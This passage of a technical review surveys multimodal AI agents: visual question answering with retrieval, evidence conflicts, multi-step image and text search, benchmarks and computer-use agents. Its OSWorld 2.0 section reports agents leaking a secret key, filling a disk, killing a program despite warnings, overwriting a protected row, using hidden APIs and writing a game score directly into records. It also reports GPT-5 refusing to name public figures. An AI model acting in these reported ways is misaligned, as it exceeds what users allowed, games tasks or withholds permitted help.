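In Chen and colleagues' system, the image lookup identified the right thing 22.2 per cent of the time, and the whole system scored 19.3 per cent on the automatically generated questions. When they gave the same answering model the correct identity, it scored 52.0 per cent. Better identification could therefore have more than doubled the score, but the system would still have got nearly half of the questions wrong because of errors at a later step.

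Multiplying 0.222 by 0.52 gives about 11.5 per cent, well below the actual 19.3 per cent. The product assumes that a wrong identification always leads to a wrong answer, but sometimes it doesn't. The answering model received passages about five candidates, so the right one could be among them without ranking first. Some questions can also be answered correctly from the wrong subject, since a similar-looking church may well stand on the same continent. Chen and colleagues found that PaLI-17B, which looked nothing up, beat the lookup systems on the least popular subjects, especially on questions about geography. It could presumably infer a region from the scenery without identifying the building.

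Image search finds things that look alike, so it can mistake one church for another. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026) replaces the usual search with one trained to match identity. Its best results, 54.7 per cent on Encyclopedic VQA and 50.8 per cent on InfoSeek, are far above the scores of 2023. Even so, *Ground Then Rank* (2026) attributes most of its own example errors on these two benchmarks to misidentification.

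Identification also seems to be the main obstacle for models that answer from stored knowledge alone. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested four recent reasoning models on ViQuAE. In 76.3 per cent of the wrong answers, the model had mistaken the thing in the photo for something else. When the question included the correct name, the models answered 84.9 per cent of those cases correctly. The name alone would therefore have fixed about 65 per cent of all the errors, with no need to look up a fact.

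Min and colleagues also tested what helps a model recall the name. They took reasoning that had led to a wrong name, inserted a sentence just before the first wrong guess and let the model continue. A general description of the image raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while a distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised it by 13.3 points. They used only questions that the model sometimes got right, so the name was in the weights and the model had failed to recall it. Cropping the image to reveal such a detail might therefore make a search unnecessary.

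By contrast, *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often failed to give the fact than to recognise the thing in the photo. The study tested four open models in stages. It first checked whether the model could recognise the thing, then asked the factual question, and after a wrong answer asked it again with the name included. On 50.7 to 63.8 per cent of questions about plants and animals, the model recognised the species but couldn't give the fact even when told the name. For celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the share was about 37 per cent. Failures to recognise the thing made up 6.4 to 26.4 per cent across both sets.

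The two studies are compatible because they measured recognition differently and asked different kinds of questions. To pass Vo and colleagues' test, a model had to accept the right name and reject three wrong ones, which is easier than producing the name. ViQuAE draws on trivia, whose facts tend to be widely published and so are likely to be in the model's weights, while few web pages discuss the native range of a particular moth. Vo and colleagues also used older models. It seems that a model often needs only the name to answer questions about something famous, but also needs a page about the subject if it is obscure.

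Vo and colleagues then trained a predictor to identify which kind of failure was likely and had GPT-5 supply the matching help, such as a name, a fact or a repaired image. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points, and in most settings the supplied facts contributed the most. GPT-5 is much stronger than the four models it helped, so an ordinary search tool might achieve less.

Obscure things are also harder to look up. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) examines 500 failures of a retrieval system on OK-VQA and attributes 38 per cent to rare subjects that the system's sources covered poorly. The paper also reports 14.2 per cent accuracy on InfoSeek for subjects with fewer than ten mentions in Wikipedia. Lookup is thus weakest on some of the subjects that models are least likely to have stored. Finding the right page isn't always enough, either. In one failure described in *Learning to Search*, an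 agent retrieved the correct page but then reasoned to a wrong answer.

### When a page contradicts stored knowledge

A retrieved page may contradict the model's stored knowledge. The model should follow the page if it gives a newer price, but not if it is about the wrong church or if someone planted it to mislead the model. The choice should depend on the evidence itself, but in recent experiments it also depended on whether the information arrived as text or as an image.

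Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave seven open models false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the subject either by name or with a photo. They used only cases in which the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave its stored answer 2 per cent of the time if the building was named and 83 per cent of the time if it was shown in a photo. For questions about who had made an artwork, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 4 to 52 per cent. The difference between names and photos varied a lot. It was small in the larger Gemma-3-27B, and almost absent in every model for questions about birth years.

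Paraselli and colleagues attribute the gap to timing. A language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers. When the question names the Eiffel Tower, early layers connect the name with the false statement, which weakens the components that would otherwise retrieve the stored fact. A photo takes more layers to become recognisable as the Eiffel Tower, and by then those components have retrieved the fact. To test this, the researchers put image vectors from late layers into the first layer, so that the photo's identity was available from the start. The rate of stored answers fell to near the rate for names.

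Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably close the gap. The gap narrowed for Gemma-3-12B, but mainly because the model gave more stored answers to questions with names.

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, changed the form of the evidence instead. They gave 13 models a passage that contradicted stored knowledge, either as text or as a picture of the same text. If $r_I$ is how often a model follows the picture and $r_T$ how often it follows the text, their measure is

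$$G = 100 \times \frac{r_I - r_T}{r_I + r_T}.$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a $G$ of 42.86 on one dataset, meaning it followed the picture 2.5 times as often as the text. On the other dataset, the ratio was about 1.6. GPT-5.4 had a weaker preference for pictures, most open models had only a slight preference, and the two LLaVA models preferred text. This could matter for an agent that receives some pages as text and others as screenshots.

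Lee and colleagues used pictures of the evidence, while Paraselli and colleagues used pictures of the subject of the question, so their results don't conflict.

Lee and colleagues also gave the models a text and a picture that contradicted both stored knowledge and each other. On one dataset, swapping the order of the two sources reversed the preference of eight of 13 models, and seven of those eight favoured whichever source came last. The newest observation always comes last in an agent's history, so an agent might give too much weight to the latest page it fetched. This is only a guess, because the study tested single prompts rather than agents.

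Instructions in the prompt did little to make the models consistent. Fine-tuning on examples of conflicts worked better but did not fully solve the problem. *CC-VQA* (2026) proposes using the photo to help resolve these conflicts. The model writes what it recalls as a passage, and the system compares this passage and the retrieved ones with the photo. This could reveal that a retrieved page is about the wrong church, if the page describes a dome and the photo shows a spire. The comparison helps much less when both passages describe the right church and differ only on the year it was finished, which a photo seldom shows.

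## Searching in many steps across images and text

A single lookup answers from whatever one query returns. A search agent can use the results to write its next query.

This can answer the concert question even if the band played the same hall on 14 and 15 May with a different opener each night. A search agent can rewrite its query to find a picture from each night and compare both with the user's photo. If the singer wears a white jacket in the user's photo and the 15 May picture, but a black one in the 14 May picture, the agent searches for the 15 May opener and stops once it finds the name.

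*DeepVoyager-VL* (2026) presents a search agent and a method for making its training questions. It uses the term "vision in the loop" for searches like this, where an image found along the way determines a later action. Here, the picture from 15 May determined the last query. Many earlier systems used the user's image only to identify something, then did the rest of the search in text.

The agent also has to judge when it has enough evidence. It may name the opener from the wrong night if it stops too early, or run out of turns if it carries on too long. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ModalSearcher* that their model tended to repeat nearly identical queries when it couldn't find a key clue. Early in reinforcement learning, almost 20 per cent of its attempts reached the turn limit, but that share fell as training went on and accuracy rose.

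### How errors multiply

As in the three-step church lookup, the chances of success multiply. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, they all succeed with probability $p^n$. For ten steps at 90 per cent each, that is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

At 95 per cent per step the chance rises to 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent it rises to 90.

Checking can recover much of the loss. Suppose the agent checks every result, catches 80 per cent of its errors and tries again once when it catches one. The chance of getting a step right becomes

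$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.972,$$

and the chance of getting ten right becomes $0.972^{10}$, or about 75 per cent. If the check also wrongly rejects one correct result in ten, each step succeeds 96.3 per cent of the time and the whole search 69 per cent, which is still almost twice the rate without checking.

This calculation assumes that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, which won't be true if the agent repeats the search that misled it. Yin and colleagues found that when the open model Qwen3-VL-8B searched for images, 70.8 per cent of its calls repeated the aim of an earlier search. Training reduced this to 51.6 per cent. The check also needs evidence that could contradict the result. A second web page may have copied its date from the first, but the jacket in the user's photo is independent of both.

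*VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 204 long search tasks, each requiring a list of intermediate results along with the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 49.52 per cent of the intermediate results right on average but solved only 25.49 per cent of the tasks. The gap was widest on tasks that require checking every member of a set, such as finding all the works in a catalogue that meet a visual condition. On these, GPT-5.5 got 44.10 per cent of the intermediate results right but solved only 6 of the 68 tasks, because one missing or wrong member makes the whole answer wrong.

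The agent solved six of the 68 tasks (8.82 per cent), which is low but more than independent errors would produce. If each task required only five correct results, each with an independent 44.10 per cent chance, the agent would solve fewer than 2 per cent of the tasks. Its correct results were probably concentrated in the easier tasks. The formula $p^n$ therefore underestimates the success rate when $p$ is an average over easy and hard tasks.

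### From MMSearch-R1 to DeepVoyager-VL

MMSearch-R1, from 2025, was an early vision-language model that learned through reinforcement learning when to search by image and when to search by text. It has 7 billion parameters and scored 53.8 per cent on MMSearch, a benchmark of questions that need a web search. The model had no crop tool, and Chng and colleagues consider it inadequate for questions that depend on a small detail in a high-resolution photo. Later projects reused FVQA, its set of training questions on facts about what a picture shows.

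SenseNova-MARS, a system by Chng and colleagues, added cropping to image and text search, so a single model could choose among all three at every turn. For the first stage of training, they kept only questions that an older model answered correctly at most once in eight attempts. For reinforcement learning, they mixed FVQA with tasks that require close inspection of large images. They also built a benchmark, HR-MMSearch, from 305 images in 4K resolution, because existing search benchmarks mostly used smaller images and asked about the scene as a whole. Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 54.4 per cent on HR-MMSearch and 74.3 per cent on MMSearch.

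The agent in *DeepVoyager-VL* has seven tools. One searches by text, one finds images that match a description, and one finds pages that match an image. The other four read a web page, open an image, crop an image and run Python. An image search returns only addresses and captions, so the agent must open an image to see it. This saves space in the history, because twenty results might otherwise add thousands of image tokens for images the agent never needed. A helper model also shortens web pages and image-search results to what is relevant to the agent's current goal.

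Opening images matters more for some questions than others. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the agent, removing the tool that opens images lowered accuracy from 39.3 to 33.3 per cent on BrowseComp-V3, where the agent often has to combine evidence from several images. On VDR-Bench, accuracy barely changed, falling from 36.0 to 35.6 per cent. Removing the helper's summaries had a similar effect to removing the image tool on BrowseComp-V3, lowering accuracy to 32.3 per cent.

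Most of what is new in DeepVoyager-VL is its training data. The new questions come from a graph that links people, places and events extracted from Wikipedia and news reports, with images attached. Each question is written by working backwards from the answer along a route through the graph that includes at least one image, and names are replaced with descriptions. A stronger model then solves the questions with the same tools, and only the trajectories that reach the right answer are kept. This produced 7,000 trajectories, which were combined with 20,000 from three earlier projects. Training used only supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning.

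Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 17.5 per cent over ten benchmarks without tools, 35.3 with the tools and 54.8 after training, so the tools and the training contributed almost equally. On three of the harder benchmarks, the borrowed trajectories raised the average from 19.2 to 40.6 per cent, and adding the new ones raised it to 46.0. The second gain could be due to more data as much as to a different kind of data.

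Yin and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model separately on three sets of 7,000 examples. One set had images at any point in the search, one had an image only at the start, and one had no images. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 47.6, 45.0 and 41.0 per cent respectively. On VisBrowse, which requires agents to find visual information on web pages, the scores were 26.6, 21.3 and 19.5. Training with images in the middle of a search therefore seems to add a benefit beyond that of an image at the start.

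Their full system, ModalSearcher, has four tools and was trained on about 16,000 worked examples, then with reinforcement learning on 5,800 more questions. It averaged 57.0 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B with the same tools. On questions that called for finding a new image, ModalSearcher searched for one 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B. Without any tools, the two models scored 14.0 and 14.4 per cent on a group of four benchmarks. The training had made the model better at finding and using information but had added hardly any useful stored knowledge.

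Differences between harnesses can be as large as these gains. In the DeepVoyager-VL harness, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.7 per cent on LiveVQA, a set of questions about recent news and videos, without training on search trajectories. SenseNova-MARS-8B, which was built by training the same model on such trajectories, has a reported score of 56.2. The order reverses on MMSearch, where SenseNova-MARS-8B has 67.8 and Qwen3-VL-8B has 61.7. The comparison is rough because the scores come from separate evaluations, but differences like these make it hard to rank training methods by scores from different papers.

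### The benchmarks

The questions in the table below all take several searches. MMSearch-Plus starts from small visual clues, which the agent must follow up and verify. In BrowseComp-V3, the agent must combine details within and across images, and it gets credit for reaching intermediate goals as well as for the answer. People wrote the questions in MM-BrowseComp, and the decisive evidence may be in a picture on a web page. *TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the newer of MM-BrowseComp's two versions, with 243 tasks that include images.

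| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score (per cent) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch-Plus | 311 | 52.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| BrowseComp-V3 | 300 | 55.0 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| MM-BrowseComp | 243 | 51.9 | GPT-5.5 |
| VisSearch-Bench | 204 | 26.47 | Kimi K3 |

The first three scores come from *DeepVoyager-VL* and the last from Wu and colleagues. Newer models may well do better.

Much of the rise on MMSearch-Plus from o3's 36.0 per cent to 52.1 may come from better harnesses rather than better models. In *DeepVoyager-VL*'s comparison, GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 19.1 per cent on the benchmark without tools, 17.2 in one harness, 34.8 in a second and 50.8 in the DeepVoyager-VL harness. The newer GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower in that last harness, at 48.6 per cent, although the gap is only about seven questions.

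VisSearch-Bench is the hardest of the four by these scores. Its reference solutions average 17.6 steps, and the longest has 61. A third of its tasks are the set tasks described above. The remaining four groups have 34 tasks each:

- In sequential search, each clue leads to the next. The agent might identify a painting, then its artist, then an exhibition.
- Some tasks combine a chain with a set, for example by finding the year a work won an award and then checking every work from that year.
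- Some ask the agent to tell apart things that look nearly the same, such as objects that differ only in a marking.
- Others depend on the layout of a picture, such as the order of objects in a row.

The best systems solved half of the layout tasks but only 11.76 per cent of the set tasks. Part of this difference may come from the harness. Wu and colleagues limited each task to 20 images, including the user's own, those found on the web and every crop. An agent that has to inspect a long list of works could reach this limit before seeing them all.

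Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 54 tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved 52. Wu and colleagues ran each system only once, so their order could easily change on a second run. GPT-5.5 got more of the intermediate results right, 49.52 per cent compared with 38.57 per cent for Kimi K3. It may be the better choice for a user who wants a partial list to check by hand.

### Questions that don't need the picture

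Sun and colleagues describe a question that comes with a photo of Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix: "What year did he give $50M to create the Hastings Initiative?" Their agent searched the web without first identifying the man and attributed the gift to Eric Schmidt. It succeeded with a new tool that identified the person first. But the question names the initiative, so a better text search could have found the year without the photo.

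Researchers often complain that benchmarks described as multimodal contain many questions that can be answered without the image, such as the ViQuAE question about 30 pieces of silver. For others, the agent needs the image only once, to identify a building or a person, and can do the rest by text search. A high score on such a benchmark is mostly evidence that the agent is good at searching text.

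Yin and colleagues removed the tool that their agent, ModalSearcher, used to find new images. Its accuracy fell by 9.2 points on VisBrowse, but by only 1.6 on MMSearch and 1.0 on BrowseComp-VL. This suggests that the last two benchmarks rarely require a picture from the web, though they may require the user's own picture, which the agent could still search with.

Newer question sets try to prevent this by testing whether questions can be answered without their images. *UNIBROWSE* (Wei, Zong and colleagues, 2026), which makes training questions for search agents, discards any image question that can still be answered with the image removed. It also creates questions in which the agent must first find something through text and then look at a picture of it. The answer might be the colour of a logo, for example. *UNIBROWSE* checks that none of the collected text states the answer.

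*DeepVoyager-VL* writes a similar condition as a formula. Let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the set of answers that fit the question $q$, the user's images $I$, the images $R$ found during the search, and all other evidence $K$. The question passes if

$$\mathcal{Y}(q, I, R, K) = \{y\} \quad \text{and} \quad |\mathcal{Y}(q, I, \varnothing, K)| > 1.$$

The images the agent finds narrow the possible answers from at least two to a single answer $y$. For example, if the question asks for the colour of a boat in a certain harbour photo, the text might leave both red and blue possible, and the agent would have to open the photo to tell which is right.

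$K$ is the weak point because it contains only the evidence the question-writers collected, while an agent searches the live web, where a blog may well mention the red boat. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own questions, which hide the need for an image but don't rule out finding the answer through text instead.

Automated checks and human reviewers screened the tasks in VisSearch-Bench for shortcuts, including page titles, captions and facts that a model might already know. Wu and colleagues then ran agents that could search and read text but couldn't see any image from the web. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, solved 46 tasks when it could open web images and 25 without them, including 20 of the same 46. So a correct answer on this benchmark doesn't always show that the agent found and understood new images. This doesn't prove that the checks failed, because the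 model could still see the images supplied with the question, and 187 of the 204 tasks have at least one.

When the agent received written descriptions of the web images instead of the images themselves, it solved 39 tasks. It failed 20 that it had solved with the images and solved 13 new ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that descriptions leave out details but make many images easier to keep track of. Some of the changes could be due to chance, since they ran each condition once.

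### Where a photo was taken and who is in it

After o3 came out, people began uploading ordinary photos to see whether it could identify the locations. A model can guess a region from the vegetation, road markings or style of building, and if it has search tools, it can also test the guess.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents*, give an example in which their agent receives a photo and the question "What is the location?" The agent crops the photo to a mountain and runs a reverse image search on the crop. The search returns a candidate name and a clearer photo. The agent then looks up the name on the web, zooms in on the clearer photo and answers "Zheduo Mountain Pass".

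Whether an agent can zoom in on an image it has found depends on the harness. Many existing systems let tools work on the user's image but not on images that other tools return. Huang and colleagues number every image as it arrives, so the agent can crop, rotate or search with any of them later.

Comparing two photos makes the method a privacy concern. "A mountain road in western China" could describe places across an enormous area, but a matching ridge line can narrow the search to one pass. Deleting the GPS coordinates that a phone stores in a photo file doesn't prevent this, because the agent works from what the picture shows. Developers would also find it hard to block such searches by looking at the tool calls, because a tourist who wants the name of a mountain and a stalker who wants to find the photographer would lead to much the same calls.

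Developers place stricter limits on identifying people. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 refused to answer questions such as who was in a photograph or where a pictured researcher worked. Sun and colleagues attribute the refusals to developers' privacy policies and note that models may refuse even when the person is a public figure and the answer is widely available online. They counted each refusal as a wrong answer.

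This may help explain why tools did so little for GPT-5 on their version of FVQA. With tools, its accuracy rose from 54.67 to 55.00 per cent, while that of the open model Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 32.67 to 62.67. Refusals are probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-5's accuracy also fell from 53.67 to 52.00 per cent on InfoSeek, where many questions are about landmarks and species rather than people.

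A refusal that one company trains into its model doesn't restrict other models. Anyone can download Qwen3-VL and connect it to the same reverse image search. In the main experiments by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 itself wrote the agents' new tools, including some that run a reverse image search and look up the result in a single call. A tool of this kind identified Reed Hastings from his photo.

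## Operating a computer from screenshots

Suppose the user who asked about the opening band now wants a ticket for its next concert. A search agent can find the date and the ticket site, but someone still has to choose a seat, fill in a form and pay. In computer use, the model does these steps itself, operating ordinary software by reading screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard actions.

### The loop

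The harness takes a screenshot and gives it to the model as an image. The model works out what is on the screen and what to do next, then writes a tool call. Browserbase's *What’s the big deal about computer use?* shows a click request much like this one:

```
{
  "name": "computer",
  "arguments": {"action": "click", "button": "left",
                "x": 1240, "y": 610}
}
```

The harness moves the pointer to that spot, clicks, waits a moment and takes a new screenshot, which is the next observation. Other actions type text, press keys, scroll or drag.

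A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up about 2,600 tokens at 28 by 28 pixels per token. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task in its tests. If a harness kept a full-size screenshot for each action, the screenshots would add about 840,000 tokens to the history.

The model also sees nothing between screenshots. In one of the tasks, a promotional pop-up drifts across a hotel-booking page. The model finds the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. The longer the model thinks, the farther the click misses. If the pop-up drifts at 50 pixels a second and the model thinks for four seconds, the click lands 200 pixels from the button.

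Some harnesses let the model send several actions at once, such as clicking a field, typing a name and moving to the next field. This reduced the average number of turns for Claude Opus 4.8 from 190.5 to 103, and the model completed slightly more tasks. The risk is that the model commits to later actions before seeing what the earlier ones did.

### Finding the button

To click a button, the model has to turn a description such as "the button that says Continue" into x and y coordinates on the screen. Researchers call this grounding, and a model needs the same skill to choose a region to crop. E2B's *how i taught an ai to use a computer* describes trying separate vision models to interpret the screen for a language model. These vision models recognised text and some icons well but couldn't tell a text field from a button. A vision-language model that outputs coordinates can both interpret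 the screen and locate the right part of it.

A model can choose the right button and still click outside it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes this problem in AppAgent, an early smartphone agent. Suppose the harness halves the width and height of the screenshot to save tokens, and the model points 10 pixels to the right of a button's centre. The harness doubles the coordinates, so the click lands 20 pixels from the centre on the real screen. A button 30 pixels wide there extends only 15 pixels to either side of its centre, so the click misses it.

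An agent can avoid using screen coordinates by reading a web page's text structure, which lists elements such as buttons and form fields. It can then ask to click the element named "submit", and the browser locates it. But the text may omit important information, such as which seats are free on a seat map drawn as a single image.

A programming interface, or API, bypasses the screen. The agent sends the ticket site a request in a fixed format, with the date and seat number, and gets a confirmation back. This is faster and more exact than clicking, but many programs have no such interface or don't open it to outsiders. OpenAI calls the screen, mouse and keyboard a "universal interface", because they work with any software a person can operate.

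### Tools that read and tools that act

An agent that operates a computer can change its state, and may not be able to undo the change. Let $s_i$ be the state of the computer, and of everything connected to it, before step $i$. A tool that only reads, such as image cropping or web search, leaves $s_{i+1} = s_i$, so the model can crop again if the first crop shows the wrong region. A tool that acts changes the state, as when a click on "Pay" moves money. The change is reversible if later actions can restore $s_i$. For example, the agent can correct a wrong name in a form before submitting it, but perhaps not afterwards.

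You can't tell what a click will do from the tool's name, because the same call can open a menu or buy a ticket, depending on what is under the pointer. A harness that requires permission for risky steps therefore has to determine the effect of each click beforehand. OpenAI designed its first agent of this kind to prompt the user before sensitive actions such as entering login details, and Google offers developers a similar optional check.

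Irreversible steps also make checking less useful. A search agent that notices an error can usually try again, which is why checking raised its chances so much in the earlier calculation. But an agent making a booking has to notice that it has chosen the wrong night before it pays.

The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* sometimes acted carelessly. One pushed a project to a code-hosting site with a secret key still in one of its files. Deleting the file afterwards would not help if someone had already copied the key. Another found that the machine had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. A third repeatedly killed an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

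### From a beta to a built-in function

Anthropic released computer use for Claude as a beta in October 2024. It ran inside a virtual computer with a few programs. In *Claude Computer Use*, the education consultant Furze (2024) had it complete an assignment on a mock coursework site. Claude took about 2 minutes 40 seconds to load the page, find the assignment and write a response that Furze called "terrible".

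OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which ran on a model it called the Computer-Using Agent. OpenAI reported that the model scored 38.1 per cent on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. The previous best was 22.0 per cent, and people scored 72.4 per cent. Five months later, the journalist Lee (2025) wrote in *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end* that Operator was the best agent he had tried, but that the standard was low.

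Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in October 2025, which Willison (2025) described as specially designed to operate a graphical interface. In June 2026 the company built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash, so one model can now search, call a developer's own functions and operate a screen. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash at 78.4 per cent on OSWorld and Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4. Both are above the human score of 72.4, though the comparison is rough because OSWorld's developers published a revised version in July 2025.

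### Why one model scores both 83 and 21 per cent

The original OSWorld has 369 tasks. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and agents need about 30 steps. A program checks the final state of the computer and marks each task as passed or failed.

XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which developed the original OSWorld, released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the rules in a guide, matching receipts in an email account to charges on a bank site, and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user, who is simulated by a language model.

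These are some of the results with a limit of 500 steps per task. Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7 could send several actions at once, as GPT-5.5 always does.

| Model | Tasks completed (per cent) | Partial credit (per cent) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 | $22.30 |
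| MiniMax M3 | 4.6 | 22.3 | $2.40 |

Counting the attempts that failed, Opus 4.8 cost about $350 for every task it completed.

Task length explains a large part of the fall from 83.4 per cent. When Opus 4.8 sent one action at a time, it averaged about 190 steps on OSWorld 2.0. If every step carried the same risk as on the original benchmark, where 30 steps succeed 83.4 per cent of the time, its success rate would be

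$$0.834^{190/30} \approx 0.32.$$

It actually completed 18.5 per cent of tasks this way, so the individual steps were probably harder too. Even on tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24 per cent. None of the models compared by task length completed a task longer than 163 minutes.

Many failures occurred because the agents lost track of the task. In a purchase-order task, a manager's messages raise the budget and change the approved supplier while the agent is working, and an agent that doesn't check for messages fills in the form using the old budget and supplier. The agents also devoted less than 7 per cent of their activity to recovering from errors and repairing them.

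The rest of the confusion comes from scoring. OSWorld 2.0 checks an average of 27 points per task. An agent that gets 25 of 27 equally weighted points right earns 93 per cent partial credit, but strict scoring counts the task as incomplete. Strict scoring makes sense for an expense claim, which the finance office will send back if one account code is wrong. Partial credit is more informative about a draft that someone will edit anyway.

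Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8 per cent includes full marks for the 20.6 per cent of tasks it completed. On the others, it therefore averaged

$$\frac{54.8 - 20.6}{100 - 20.6} \approx 43 \text{ per cent}.$$

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit. This is a large improvement on the earlier partial-credit score of 54.8 per cent, which is the right comparison rather than the 20.6 per cent completion rate. But the new score doesn't determine how many tasks Astra completed. If Astra also averaged 43 per cent on the tasks it didn't finish, it completed about 52 per cent of all tasks, but if it averaged 60 per cent on them, it completed only about 32 per cent.

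News reports can confuse partial credit with the share of tasks completed. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, takes a 73 per cent score for an agent called Sai to mean that it could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help. The article also gives 62.57 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores look much more like partial credit, since GPT-5.5 earned 49.5 per cent in partial credit but completed only 13.0 per cent of tasks. An agent could average 73 per cent and still fail many tasks, for example by getting one field wrong in an expense claim.

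The harness matters here too. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets the agent run shell commands directly as well as use the mouse and keyboard, while the main official tests typically rely on mouse and keyboard alone. It also uses a different model to simulate the user and to grade answers that a program can't check.

### Whether computer use is solved

After Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out, Furze wrote in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026) that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved". He regularly uses a Claude browser extension for website management, course material updates and business administration. His experience is good evidence that agents have become useful for this kind of work, and the change since his 2024 test is striking. But he can quickly see whether a web page has come out right, and most of these jobs are probably much shorter than the tasks in OSWorld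 2.0.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, expects scores on OSWorld 2.0 to climb as they did on the original, and Astra's partial score suggests the climb has begun. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points of partial credit on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. However, graphical software is the main tool in only 34 per cent of its public tasks, so a model could gain those points without getting better at using a screen. OS-Omni, also from November, tests agents on six platforms, including Windows, macOS and Android. Ellis (2026), in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, reports that agents still fall well short of people on its long tasks.

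Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) raises a sharper objection, that agents mostly avoid the visual interface. It was written in July, before the models that impressed Furze. In the hotel-booking task with the drifting pop-up, GPT-5.5 found the site's internal API in its source code and sent the reservation there. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a browser game but tried to write a score of 150 directly into the game's records. Steelman Labs concludes that agents bypassed most of the tasks because they can't use a mouse as well as a person can. The company is developing a separate, faster model to control the mouse, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation.

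*OSWorld 2.0* supports the claim that models "mostly avoid the interface" for GPT-5.5 but not for Opus 4.7. It sorts each run by its main strategy, using labels that GPT-5.5 assigned and people checked. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or APIs in 78 per cent of tasks. Opus 4.7 did so in 37 per cent, and worked mainly with mouse and keyboard in another 37 per cent.

The paper also counts runs in which an agent bypassed the visible interface in ways that could be unsafe. GPT-5.5 did so in 27 of its 108 runs and Opus 4.7 in 45 of its 108, a third overall. By far the most common type was changing the system's settings or environment, which Opus 4.7 did in 35 runs. Only six runs by GPT-5.5 and three by Opus 4.7 involved hidden APIs, as in the hotel booking.

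Writing code is sometimes an acceptable way to do the task. When GPT-5.5 had to combine two pictures in an image editor, it wrote a Python script. That is fine if the user only wants the finished picture, but not if they want a file with layers they can edit. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals.

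The two models' results don't support Steelman Labs' further argument that clicking directly would be cheaper than these workarounds. GPT-5.5 wrote about 37,000 tokens per task and completed 14 tasks, while Opus 4.7, which clicked more, wrote about 150,000 and completed 15. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clicking. A dedicated mouse-control model might be cheaper than both, but the company's note includes a demonstration video and no measurement.

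*OSWorld 2.0* attributes the failures mainly to lost information and missing checks rather than poor clicking. But its labels record trouble with the visual interface in 46 per cent of Opus 4.7's runs and 20 per cent of GPT-5.5's, which suggests that clicking and reading the screen still matter.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) also found click mistakes among the failures of recent models. The benchmark, published in September, has over 300 tasks and uses language models to judge whether an agent achieved each of more than 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 per cent, compared with 83.4 on OSWorld. Credit for subgoals would normally raise a score, because an unfinished task still earns something. The score may be lower because some runs reached the right final state but skipped steps the judges expected, though strict judging could also explain it.

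## How models are trained to call tools

Developers usually train an agent with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, whether it crops photos, searches the web or clicks buttons. The reinforcement learning stage mostly relies on an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This reward is easy to compute but is a poor measure of whether the tool calls helped.

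### From examples to practice

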